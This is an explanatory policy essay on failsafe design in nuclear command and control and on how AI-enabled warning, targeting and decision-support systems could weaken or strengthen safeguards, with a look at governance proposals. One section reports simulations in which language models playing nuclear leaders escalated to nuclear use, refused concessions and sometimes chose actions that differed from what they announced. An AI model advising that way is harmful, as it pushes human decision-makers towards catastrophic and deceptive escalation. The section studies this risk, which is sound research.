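# Could nuclear-armed states with AI-enabled forces agree on a shared norm of failsafe design?

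## What does failsafe mean for nuclear weapons?

Failsafe design means building nuclear weapons, their command systems and the procedures around them so that a fault, an intruder or a false alarm does not end in a nuclear explosion. Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) recognises only the first five as nuclear-weapon states. Diplomats call these five the P5, and the three Western allies among them, the United States, the United Kingdom and France, the P3. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

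"Failsafe" comes from engineering, where it describes how a device behaves when it breaks. Air pressure holds a train's brakes off, for example, so a burst hose stops the train. Nuclear weapon designers apply the same principle. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the US Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear weapons, distinguishes reliability, which concerns what must work, from safety, which concerns how things fail. Modern American warheads therefore contain a "weaklink", a component that the weapon needs to detonate and that breaks early in a fire or crash. This disables the weapon while the barriers that keep stray current out of its firing system are still intact.

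### Three events to prevent

*Guarding the unthinkable* (Berghofer, 2025), a policy brief for the European Leadership Network, defines failsafe as safeguards against the unauthorised, accidental or mistaken use of a nuclear weapon. *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe* (Andreasen, 2024) uses the same three adjectives.

Unauthorised use means that someone without the right to do so, such as a terrorist with a stolen bomb, sets off or launches a weapon. Accidental use means that a weapon explodes without anyone intending it, for instance when an aircraft carrying a bomb crashes and the impact or fire sets the bomb off. Mistaken use means that a leader with full authority orders a strike in the mistaken belief that an attack is under way. In that case, everyone involved may be following the rules. Warning systems have produced that belief before. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a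 study for the Federation of American Scientists, describes two American false warnings of a Soviet attack, one caused in 1979 by a training tape at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian warning command, and the other in 1980 by a faulty computer chip. Both times, nuclear forces went to a higher state of alert.

Coded locks guard against theft and weaklinks against fire, but neither prevents a launch ordered sincerely on bad information. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) sets four standards: weapons must not produce a nuclear yield in an accident, be deliberately armed or launched without an order from competent authority, be armed or launched inadvertently, or be open to unauthorised physical or digital access. A president who ordered a launch on a false warning would breach none of these. Protection against mistaken use has to come from the sensors,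 the people who interpret their data and the time a leader has to question the warning.

Andreasen, who worked on defence policy and arms control at the US National Security Council, therefore defines failsafe broadly. The definition includes checks on the president's sole authority to order a strike, a promise not to use nuclear weapons first, and devices that could destroy a missile in flight after a mistaken launch. Some of these are changes to nuclear policy, and a government could reject all of those changes while accepting better locks.

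### The Air Force concept of 1958

The U.S. Air Force's 1958 *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS* contains one of the first known uses of "failsafe" for nuclear operations. The chief of staff feared that Soviet weapons would destroy the alert bombers of Strategic Air Command, the American long-range bomber force, on the ground, because early warning was poor, decisions were slow, and nobody had standing authority to launch the aircraft in time. Launching them at the first alarm would save them, but would also send nuclear bombers towards the Soviet Union on what might be a false alarm.

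The Air Force briefed bomber crews before take-off to turn for home at a given point on the route unless they had received a "go" word. Time magazine's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent* adds that the point varied with every mission and that a crew that received the word still had to check it with its base. From 1 March 1958, the commander of the bomber force had instructions to launch the alert aircraft under this rule automatically in a defence emergency.

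Under this rule, a bomber that received no clear "go" order would turn back, whether because of a broken radio, a destroyed headquarters or a muddled message. In tests the "go" word had reached 95 per cent of the aircraft, which the chief of staff counted as a success. At that rate, the safeguard would have made about one bomber in twenty turn back in a real war with its bombs still on board. The Air Force adopted the concept so that it could launch sooner, and expected it to strengthen deterrence.

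It did not work for missiles. The same memorandum warned that future radars would show false targets and that a missile could not turn back once launched. A government could send bombers in response to a warning and find out afterwards whether it was true, but it has to check the warning before launching missiles.

### From sensor to leader to weapon

That checking takes place in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). NC3 consists of the sensors, people, procedures and links through which leaders learn of an attack, give a nuclear order and have their forces carry it out. The American system is the best documented. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes more than 250 components, many of them decades old. Successive programmes added them piece by piece.

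Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile within minutes of lift-off, and ground radars then follow it through the middle of its flight. The United States wants both kinds of evidence before it judges that an attack is real. The official term for this, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), is "dual phenomenology". The two sources are independent and work on different physical principles, so a fault in one sensor is not enough to confirm an attack. Command centres then connect the president with the secretary of defence and senior commanders. A president who decides to strike proves his or her identity with codes from a card and chooses among prepared options. The order then goes out as a coded message to missile silos, submarines and bombers.

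Detection, cross-checking, the conference and the transmission of the order must all happen within a missile's flight time, and the leader has only the time left over to decide. According to Hays, a state would have 15 to 30 minutes' warning of an intercontinental attack, but only minutes if the missiles were fired from submarines or from within the region.

The deadline is partly a choice. It applies to a leader who wants to fire before the incoming missiles land, perhaps fearing that they will destroy the country's own missiles or cut its communications. A leader prepared to absorb the attack and retaliate afterwards has more time to find out whether it is real. Hays notes that the United States is deliberately unclear about which it would do.

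Nuclear command systems differ between states. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) contrasts the vast Cold War networks of the United States and Russia with China's simpler, newer one and with the centralised systems of India and Pakistan, whose command hubs are close to the political leadership. Small, centralised systems are easier to supervise but may have single points of failure. Hayes, Kampmark and colleagues (2019), reporting on a workshop of fifty specialists, found no common standards of NC3 performance among nuclear-armed states.

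### Always and never

Each of these systems must ensure that the weapons always work when the proper authority orders their use and never work otherwise. The Institute for Security and Technology (2020), an American think tank, credits the political scientist Peter Feaver with naming this the always/never problem.

Negative control serves the "never" by preventing nuclear weapons from being used without a valid order. The standard example is a permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock that keeps a weapon from being armed without the right code. Positive control serves the "always" by ensuring that forces carry out a valid order. Airborne command posts are one example, because they can pass on the president's order after an attack has destroyed the command centres on the ground. The terms can be confusing in older documents. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified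 American records, Strategic Air Command used the name "Positive Control" for its system of holding bombers back until they received a go-code. Berghofer classifies the same system as negative control, as most writers now would.

The two demands conflict. A lock can jam, or its code can fail to arrive, when the order is genuine. Giving local commanders the means to fire on their own protects against the loss of the capital, but it also increases the number of people who could fire without permission. How a state balances the two demands depends on what it fears. The Institute for Security and Technology observes that some states cannot accept a force that would "fail impotent" in the worst case, and that they may loosen their controls as a crisis deepens, when a false alarm would do the most harm.

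The extreme form of that preference is the "fail-deadly" system, which guarantees retaliation even if an attack has killed the leadership or cut its communications. A broken link in a failsafe system means that nothing happens, whereas in a fail-deadly system it may count towards a decision to fire, and some designs would retaliate automatically. Hays describes American planners around 1960 trying to build both properties into the same system, and an arsenal can have locks on every warhead as well as arrangements for firing after the capital has been destroyed.

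### Where AI enters the chain

AI-enabled forces are nuclear or conventional forces that use machine learning for warning, analysis, planning, targeting or operation. They can use it at almost every stage. Warning software can merge satellite and radar data faster than people can, separate warheads from decoys and reduce false alarms. Intelligence analysts can use machine learning to search images and intercepted signals for changes in a rival's behaviour. Planners can use it to reorder targets and strike options as new information comes in, and decision-support tools can forecast where missiles will land and recommend a response within moments. Communications software can route orders around jammed or damaged links, and maintenance models can flag parts that are likely to fail.

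Saltini and colleagues expect AI to be used mainly for warning and decision support, followed by targeting. Much of the evidence is classified, so their forecast rests on official statements and on what modernisation programmes seem to require, but it is broadly plausible. These uses would put AI in the part of nuclear command and control that guards against mistaken use. Better analysis there could give a leader more time, but a new kind of error could mislead them.

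AI in conventional forces also matters because most American NC3 systems serve both nuclear and conventional missions, which specialists call entanglement. Hays gives the example of a family of communications satellites that the United States certified to carry nuclear orders but uses mostly for ordinary military traffic. If an enemy's software selected such a satellite as a target in a conventional war, the enemy would also be attacking the link that carries nuclear orders, whether or not anyone intended to.

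Governments usually respond to worries about AI by promising to keep a human in the loop. The Arms Control Association's factsheet *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, distinguishes three levels of human involvement. With a human in the loop, a system cannot act until a person decides that it should. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, no person takes part.

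These definitions leave open which actions a human has to approve. The United States has promised a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the narrower principle of human control over the decision itself. A fully automatic warning system that reported to a human president would satisfy that principle but could well break the US promise.

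### How strong a norm can be

A norm is a shared expectation about how states behave, with or without a treaty. A failsafe norm would be the expectation that each nuclear-armed state maintains its safeguards and examines them in failsafe reviews. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, describes a failsafe review as a periodic, comprehensive review of a state's nuclear weapon systems.

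Norms differ in how much they require of states, and it is useful to distinguish three levels. The weakest is a shared principle, where states broadly agree on an idea but none commits to anything specific. A public pledge is stronger because a government has said in its own name what it will do, and others can hold it to its word. The strongest is a standard that describes conduct precisely enough for an informed person to tell whether a state has complied.

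The principle of human control over nuclear weapons has reached the middle of that range. The Arms Control Association finds a "broad but loose consensus" on it, and records statements from the P5, India and Pakistan but none from North Korea or Israel. The states' wording varies, and they have no agreed definitions, constraints or guidelines for using AI in nuclear operations.

The American requirement that two kinds of sensor confirm an attack is an example of the strongest form of norm within a single country. An officer who declared an attack confirmed from one satellite's data would have broken this rule, and colleagues could point that out. Nuclear-armed states have no equally precise rule among themselves about AI.

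## How does AI change the ways in which safeguards fail?

The American rule that two kinds of sensor must confirm an attack works because satellites and radars seldom fail for the same reason at the same time. If one piece of software interprets the data from both, a single fault can make both give a false warning. AI also introduces faults that are harder to find than a broken part, and it affects how quickly and critically people examine a warning. The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980, and a Soviet one in 1983, show what the older safeguards depended on.

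### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon showed a massive Soviet missile attack because someone had loaded a training tape into a computer that was handling live warnings. Fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, though the president was not aboard. Officers then checked directly with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected no missiles, and the alert ended within minutes.

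On 3 June 1980, a chip worth less than a dollar failed in a communications computer. Screens at Strategic Air Command showed incoming missiles, the number of which kept changing, and bomber crews started their engines. NORAD, which supplied the warnings, saw no attack on its own screens, and its sensors had not detected one.

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that he did not trust the system and thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. Ground radars, which would have picked up real missiles some minutes later, detected nothing. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the heat of rocket engines.

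The American officers stopped their alarms by checking the sensors directly, bypassing the computers that had failed. Petrov had no second sensor to consult in time, so he relied on what he knew about nuclear strategy and the satellites, none of which was in the satellite data.

Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, argues that an AI system that combined all the warning data would almost certainly have taken the 1979 training tape for a real attack. A realistic training tape contains everything the sensors would report in a real attack, so only someone who could look beyond those data would recognise it as false. This argument applies to an AI system that gets its data from the contaminated computer, but one connected directly to the radars and satellites would have found no sign of an attack there, as the officers did. The risk of this failure therefore depends heavily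 on where in the warning chain a state puts the software.

### What a second alarm is worth

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on keeping the sensors separate. Suppose that the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is 1 in 1,000,000. A country has two warning channels, satellites and radars, and each detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. One of them sounds the alarm. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that the attack is real:

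(0.99 × 0.000001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.001, or about 0.1 per cent.

Over a million days (about 2,700 years), the country can expect one attack and about 1,000 false alarms from the channel, so almost every alarm is false.

If the two channels are independent, both give a false alarm on the same day only once in a million days, and a double alarm is about as likely to be real as false. But if both rely on the same AI component, the second might give a false alarm in 1 of every 10 cases in which the first does. The country could then expect 100 false double alarms in a million days, or one every 27 years, and the chance that a double alarm is real would fall to about 1 per cent.

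| What the leader sees | Real attacks detected per million days | False alarms per million days | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 0.99 | 1,000 | about 0.1% |
| Two alarms, independent channels | 0.98 | 1 | about 50% |
| Two alarms, shared AI component | 0.98 | 100 | about 1% |

Independence between channels is therefore a safeguard in its own right, and a state can lose it while improving every sensor it has. Suppose that the AI component made each channel ten times less prone to false alarms but linked their errors in 1 case out of 10. A double alarm would then have about a 9 per cent chance of being real, far less than with the older, independent sensors. Each channel would have to become a hundred times less prone to false alarms than before to make up for the link. If the channels improved tenfold and stayed independent, a double alarm would be real about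 99 per cent of the time.

If one channel sounds the alarm but an independent one detects nothing, the chance of an attack is only about 1 in 100,000. The American officers had this kind of evidence against an attack in 1979 and 1980. A fault that affects both channels removes that evidence.

The example unrealistically keeps the daily risk of attack constant. In a severe crisis, a leader might estimate that risk at 1 in 1,000, and a single alarm from one channel would then mean about a 50 per cent chance of attack. The same technical fault is therefore much more dangerous when leaders already expect a war.

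### Faults that two sensors can share

Nobody has ever fired a nuclear missile at a nuclear-armed state, so a machine-learning model has no real data on how a nuclear war begins. It can learn what a launch looks like from the many test missiles and space rockets that warning satellites have seen, but its designers have to train it on simulated attacks. The false alarm of 1979 came from a tape of a simulated attack, and a model trained on such material might be particularly likely to mistake a simulation for a real attack. Two models from different contractors could also make the same mistakes if both had learned from the same simulations.

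Operators would struggle to discover the link between the channels from experience. In the example above, they might wait 27 years before both channels first gave a false alarm together. Until then, the channels would look independent unless somebody compared their individual errors.

Rare events also distort the confidence that a model reports. Designers often train a classifier on roughly equal numbers of positive and negative examples, because positive examples would otherwise be too scarce. A model trained this way on the sensors in the example would treat attack and peace as equally likely on any given day, and would put the chance of attack after a single alarm at 99.9 per cent, when the correct figure is 0.1 per cent. Designers can adjust for this, but only by supplying their own estimate of how likely a nuclear attack is.

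An officer who received such a figure might be unable to find out how the system arrived at it. Lin explains that a machine-learning system stores what it has learned in a vast set of numbers, from which people generally cannot extract comprehensible rules. It can identify signals that tend to go with an attack, but it cannot give a causal explanation without other methods. Engineers in 1980 could find and replace the faulty chip, but engineers investigating a false alarm from a learned model might not know what had gone wrong or whether they had fixed it.

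Errors can also spread between systems. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that when several AI models feed into one another, a small mistake in one can have disproportionate effects further along. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who once led the Pentagon's AI programme Project Maven, saw no evidence in 2025 that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its NC3, but he thought its use in neighbouring systems almost certain. For example, a language model might summarise intelligence for some other purpose, and the summary might end up in an assessment for nuclear planners with no note of how it was made. Two reports that seemed to confirm each other could then both come from the same model. The model would be a shared component, as in the earlier example, but no wiring diagram would show it.

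An adversary might try to cause such errors. Shanahan mentions fabricated recordings of political or military leaders, and disinformation designed to distort warning indicators or a military's internal communications. A trick that works against one copy of a model will probably work against every other copy, whereas human analysts differ in what they notice.

Image recognition can fail even when nobody is trying to deceive it. According to Pentagon data from 2024 quoted by Air Force Times, Maven's software identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, the software's accuracy fell below 30 per cent. The software has changed since then and these figures are probably out of date, but they show how much an average can mislead a commander about performance in poor conditions.

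### When people defer to the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's conclusion too readily. Shanahan expects it to be worst in a crisis, when people are short of time and under extreme stress. Lin points out that a national leader who received all information through an AI system would have nothing to judge its recommendation against, and so could do little except agree.

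Experiments suggest that how much people defer to AI depends on how much they know about it. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft identification task, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People who knew a little relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the results may not carry over to trained officers at a warning centre. The pattern does fit Petrov, an engineer who doubted his satellites because he knew how new they were.

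It also suggests that a short introductory course in AI might make officers more trusting without making them better at spotting errors. Users will also come to trust a system that is nearly always right, so an operator who has seen it perform well for ten years has good reason to believe it when it is wrong.

### Less time to check

AI can speed up everything that happens before a nuclear decision, including the conventional war from which a nuclear war would most likely grow. It does not shorten the missiles' flight time. The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is the largest example so far of targeting sped up by AI. On its first day, a strike hit a girls' elementary school in the southern city of Minab.

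American forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, it combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into a single picture of the battlefield, identified the unit best placed to attack each target and suggested how to do it. The attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds, although many people will have worked in parallel and planners had no doubt prepared some targets in advance.

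The strike on the school killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, according to the Newsweek analysis *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Other reports give slightly different numbers. US officials have confirmed to several news organisations that American forces were involved, but the Pentagon had not released the findings of its inquiry by 26 November.

The cause is in dispute. Soon after the strike, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people working from outdated information. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance at the site, but a reviewer would have had to compare them with older images to notice the change. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst had written a note about the site in 2019, but nobody saw it because the military's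 databases did not exchange information.

*Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (IBTimes UK, 2026) describes an unreleased Pentagon review that reportedly lists three contributing factors: outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's system. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Outlook India, September 2026).

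These accounts agree that the information was old. They differ over whether AI made people less likely to notice, and the public evidence does not settle that question. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence on each target. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, thought the greatest danger was that nobody would check the results afterwards, whether a person or a machine had made the decision. Such checks may be difficult. In March 2026 a US military spokesperson, answering questions about a different strike for Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), said that the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific airstrikes.

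Minab was a conventional strike, and nuclear planners choose targets under very different rules, but it illustrates a general weakness of human review. A reviewer who consults the same outdated record as the software is not an independent check and will tend to approve the same mistakes. More time helps only if the reviewer uses it to look for another source, as the officers did in 1979.

### Language models in a simulated nuclear crisis

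Military staffs are also exploring language models as advisers, which raises the question of what these models would recommend under pressure. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear superpowers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

Both sides moved at the same time. On every turn a model wrote an assessment of the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced the chosen action with a more aggressive one to imitate an accident. Only the side that had the accident knew it was one.

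The models used tactical nuclear weapons, which are designed for use on or near a battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. After 268 nuclear threats and strikes, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in every game with one.

All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, according to the paper's main text, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser action and the accident rule turned it into all-out war. Some footnotes, however, describe the same moves as GPT-5.2's own choices. If the main text is right, accidents caused two of the three wars, after deliberate escalation had brought both sides close enough to all-out war for an accident to start it.

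A simulation like this cannot show how likely a real war is or how a real government would use such a model. The states were fictional, the rules rewarded victory, and some scenarios included a warning that the players' opportunity might not come again. No humans played for comparison. Each deadline was tied to a particular scenario, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story. The models also acted as leaders, with no human to overrule them, and Payne notes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. Developers have since replaced all three models with newer ones.

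The result about deadlines is still useful for testing, because an evaluator who had tried GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would have called it cautious. Older models were erratic in cruder ways. In Rivera and colleagues' *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow human preferences ordered a full nuclear attack and gave the reason "I just want to have peace in the world." Any officer would reject that advice but would find the fluent strategic arguments in Payne's games much harder to dismiss.

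### When AI threatens the other side's forces

One country's AI can also weaken another country's safeguards, even when it works as intended. Submarines and mobile missile launchers survive an attack because an enemy cannot find them. Shanahan and Lin both fear that AI combined with better sensors could make them easier to find. A state that expected to lose its weapons in a first strike would have a reason to use them early. It might also give local commanders more authority to fire, or plan to launch as soon as it received a warning. Each of these steps would weaken negative control.

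Even an AI capability that does not exist could cause instability, because governments on both sides have to plan for what they cannot rule out. Shanahan observes that the mere perception that a rival is handing nuclear functions to AI could be destabilising, and the same is surely true of a rumour that the rival's AI can track submarines.

Entangled satellites create a similar danger, even if AI has no connection with nuclear command. If one state's AI system attacked them in a conventional war, Lin warns, the enemy could see a strategic threat. The enemy could then make a mistaken decision even if every lock and human check on that state's nuclear weapons worked perfectly.

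The harm a false warning can do depends on the weapons as well as the software. For example, Lin writes that a false warning would put less pressure on a US president to launch if the country did not have land-based missiles in silos, which are vulnerable to a first strike.

### Where AI could prevent mistakes

None of the three Cold War alarms involved AI, and people and ordinary computers have caused many other disasters. O'Connor compares Minab with a 1988 incident in which the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Investigators blamed errors by the overwhelmed crew. A fair assessment of AI would compare its failures with those of the people and machines it would replace or assist.

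Shanahan accepts that AI could improve warning and maintenance, make warheads safer, and track an adversary's forces more consistently. Lin suggests using it to resolve conflicting signals faster and to help control access to nuclear weapons. The US military, for instance, continuously assesses the reliability of people who work with nuclear weapons, which produces more information than supervisors can easily read. Software could flag the cases that a person should examine, and a mistake would usually lead to an unnecessary interview.

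The most attractive potential benefit of AI is more time to decide. If software can rule out a false alarm in thirty seconds where people now need five minutes, a leader gains four and a half minutes to think or do nothing. The leader could lose that time if commanders used the faster analysis to prepare a strike sooner, or if the government came to expect a decision as soon as the assessment arrived. Shanahan concludes that the dangers of faster decisions and less human involvement probably outweigh the benefits, but this is a judgement about how governments will behave, and nobody has the data to test it.

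Whether AI improves warning depends a good deal on what it is used for. A model that merges satellite and radar data into one verdict can create the shared fault in the calculation above, while a separate model that looks for contradictions adds a check. After Minab, some targeting experts proposed automatically comparing military target lists with public services such as Google Maps and sending any anomaly to a person, according to The Decoder. A nuclear equivalent would compare the warning screens with raw sensor data. It could have exposed the training tape in 1979 within seconds, without judging whether the Soviet Union was about to attack.

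## What could a common failsafe standard require?

A full failsafe standard would cover the weapons, the people who guard them or interpret warnings, and the AI that assists those people. An automatic check on the warning screens would be one small part of it. The United States has published rules for weapons and people that are detailed enough for other states to adapt, but only proposals exist for AI.

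### Safer weapons

In the early 1950s, American crews kept a bomb's nuclear material separate until shortly before use, so a crash could not cause a nuclear explosion. Later in the decade, the military moved to sealed weapons with the material already inside, which could be used sooner. Weaver, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs safety components for American nuclear weapons, writes in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that the sealed weapons' safety depended partly on switches that a loose wire or a bored crew member could turn on.

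On 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber carrying two such bombs broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. One bomb fell freely and broke apart on the ground. The other came down by parachute. The break-up and the fall damaged or activated three of that bomb's four safety mechanisms, but the fourth, a simple low-voltage switch, was still set to "safe". A Sandia engineer who later studied the accident pointed out that crews had flown other bombs with this switch on because of shorted wires or human error.

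To prevent accidental arming, engineers designed the "stronglink", a gate in the barrier around the parts a weapon needs to detonate. It opens only for one complex pattern of pulses, which lightning or a short circuit is extremely unlikely to produce, and locks if it receives any other signal. The Department of Defense requires two independent stronglinks. A person has to enter the pattern for the first, and that pattern must not be stored in the weapon. The second opens only when the weapon is moving as it would on its way to a target. The weaklink is the backup in case a fire is hot enough to destroy the barrier.

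In January 1966, a B-52 with four nuclear weapons collided with its refuelling tanker near Palomares in Spain. When two of the weapons hit the ground, their conventional explosive went off and scattered radioactive material, but there was no nuclear explosion. The United States shipped home about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and vegetation.

The American rule for crashes and fires is one-point safety. Such an accident would probably set off a warhead's explosive at a single point, and the chance that this produces a nuclear yield greater than four pounds (1.8 kilograms) of TNT must not exceed one in a million. One-point safety does not prevent contamination. Insensitive explosive makes contamination less likely because it is much harder to set off by shock or heat, but it is heavier and bulkier, so the United States does not use it in every warhead.

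Two years after Palomares, another B-52 crashed near Thule air base in Greenland, and fire destroyed all four of its nuclear weapons. Crews removed some 6,700 cubic metres of contaminated ice, snow and water. The day after the crash, the United States permanently ended the flights that had kept armed bombers in the air around the clock. Ending the flights prevented more accidents of this kind than any new component could have.

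Also in 1968, Pentagon official Carl Walske set the limits that still apply. Before a weapon receives its arming signals, the chance of a nuclear explosion must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million per accident. According to Weaver, it was often unclear before then whether a stated risk applied to one weapon or all of them, and to a year or a lifetime. It was also often unclear whether the figure included the chance of an accident happening.

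Experience cannot show that a weapon meets these limits. Thirty accidents without a nuclear explosion would be compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a risk of nearly one in ten per accident. Supporting a claim of one in a million would take about three million such accidents. Sandia's safety engineers concluded that they had too few accidents to work with, so they studied how components behaved in fires instead. They found that circuit boards melted and shorted, and that wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch. They then based the design on physical principles that would hold in accidents nobody had foreseen.

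The military was slow to adopt the results. In the early 1990s, *Nuclear weapon safety*, written by an expert panel, found that most American weapons would still have to be modified or retired to meet the modern criteria. A common standard would therefore have to give existing weapons decades to comply, or apply only to new ones.

PALs, the coded locks on nuclear weapons, protect against people rather than accidents, so their codes have to be secret, whereas a stronglink's pattern has to be unlike anything that occurs by chance. A PAL's code also has to arrive in time, and a submarine that had lost contact with its government might never receive it. A rule that every weapon must have a PAL would be harder to accept for a state that relies on submarines than for one that keeps its bombs at guarded air bases. Governments would more readily accept a duty to prevent unauthorised use by "technical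 or procedural means", but they could claim that almost any arrangement met it.

Foreign governments would rarely notice a breach of these rules, because the links and locks are inside the weapon.

### Reliable people

At least two authorised people must be present whenever anyone has access to an American nuclear weapon, and each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. Both must also have passed a reliability programme, which involves a security investigation, a medical evaluation, a check of personnel files and qualifications, and an interview. Supervisors reassess them periodically and remove anyone who no longer meets the standard.

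The two-person rule's requirement that both people understand the task would be a useful model for AI. A second person who cannot recognise a mistake cannot stop it. The same is true of an officer who approves a computer's assessment with no means of checking it, even though the state could truthfully say that it had a human in the loop.

The American rule that two kinds of sensor must confirm an attack would be harder to extend to all nine states, because several have no early-warning satellites of their own. A common rule could still forbid states to treat an attack as confirmed on only one kind of evidence, without requiring them to buy satellites. A state that had only radars would then have to wait for another kind of evidence, even if that meant waiting for the first explosion.

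Daryl Kimball, the director of the Arms Control Association, wants all nuclear-armed states to move away from postures that call for prompt retaliation (Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*), which would give their leaders more time. This would probably do more to prevent mistaken use than any improvement in software, but a state with vulnerable missile silos would have to accept that it might lose them. A more modest rule would require each state to be able to wait, with communications that could survive a first strike and at least one war plan that does not depend on launching before that strike lands. Other governments could see some of the equipment this requires, such as airborne command posts, but not the plans.

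### Destroying a missile in flight

Andreasen proposes devices that could destroy a missile after a mistaken launch, which would give a leader one last chance to correct the error. Test missiles already carry such devices in case they go off course.

The main objection to putting remote self-destruct systems on nuclear missiles is that an enemy might learn how to trigger them and destroy a country's whole retaliatory strike in flight. Even a suspicion that an enemy had learned how could weaken deterrence. Designers would also have to decide what a missile does when it receives no signal. If it flies on, a broken radio link would prevent anyone from stopping a mistaken launch, but if it destroys itself, an enemy could defeat the strike just by jamming the link.

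The device would be most useful after an accidental or unauthorised launch, because a government would recognise at once that the launch was wrong. After a launch ordered on a false warning, it would help only if the leader discovered the mistake during the missile's flight. A leader who expected to be able to cancel a strike might also order it sooner, as the Air Force in 1958 was willing to launch its bombers early because they could turn back. Foreign inspectors could hardly examine the device without learning something about how to set it off. These problems make it a poor candidate for a common rule, though a state could still consider it in its own failsafe review.

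### Rules for AI

In July 2026, a group of Nobel laureates and other experts called for a treaty to prohibit "reckless integration" of AI in nuclear weapons operations, as Clarke (2026) reports in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. No government would call its own plans reckless, so such a treaty would need to define the word. Four publications from 2025 suggest what the definition might include.

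Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, which appeared in the Texas National Security Review, sets out five principles:

- Humans remain the most important element of nuclear command and control.
- The risks of AI depend on a state's whole nuclear posture.
- States are very unlikely to agree on limits, because they could not verify them.
- Each state can reduce the risks of its own AI.
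- AI can also strengthen human control.

The other three publications are more hopeful about agreement. Su, Wan and colleagues' *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (2025), written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), lists options for governments. Saltini's *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (2025), a brief for the European Leadership Network, proposes thresholds for the use of AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025) grew out of meetings between experts from the P5 countries.

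| Clause | Lin | Su and colleagues | Saltini | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No automated launch authority | "Meaningful" human control | Ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems | Human oversight is necessary but not sufficient | Humans initiate and execute all nuclear decisions; air gap between warning and launch systems |
| Independent warning channel | No specific rule | No specific rule | Redundant systems alongside AI | A second source of input wherever AI detects threats |
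| Testing | Prefer tasks with a clear right answer | Thorough testing and validation standards | Assess the model, its role and the degree of human control together | International testing and performance standards |
| Safe fallback | The rest of the system works without the AI | Shutdown mechanism | No AI failure may lead to catastrophe | Redundant algorithms trained on different data |
| Software updates | No specific rule | Regular review and updates | No specific rule | Regular national inspections and audits |

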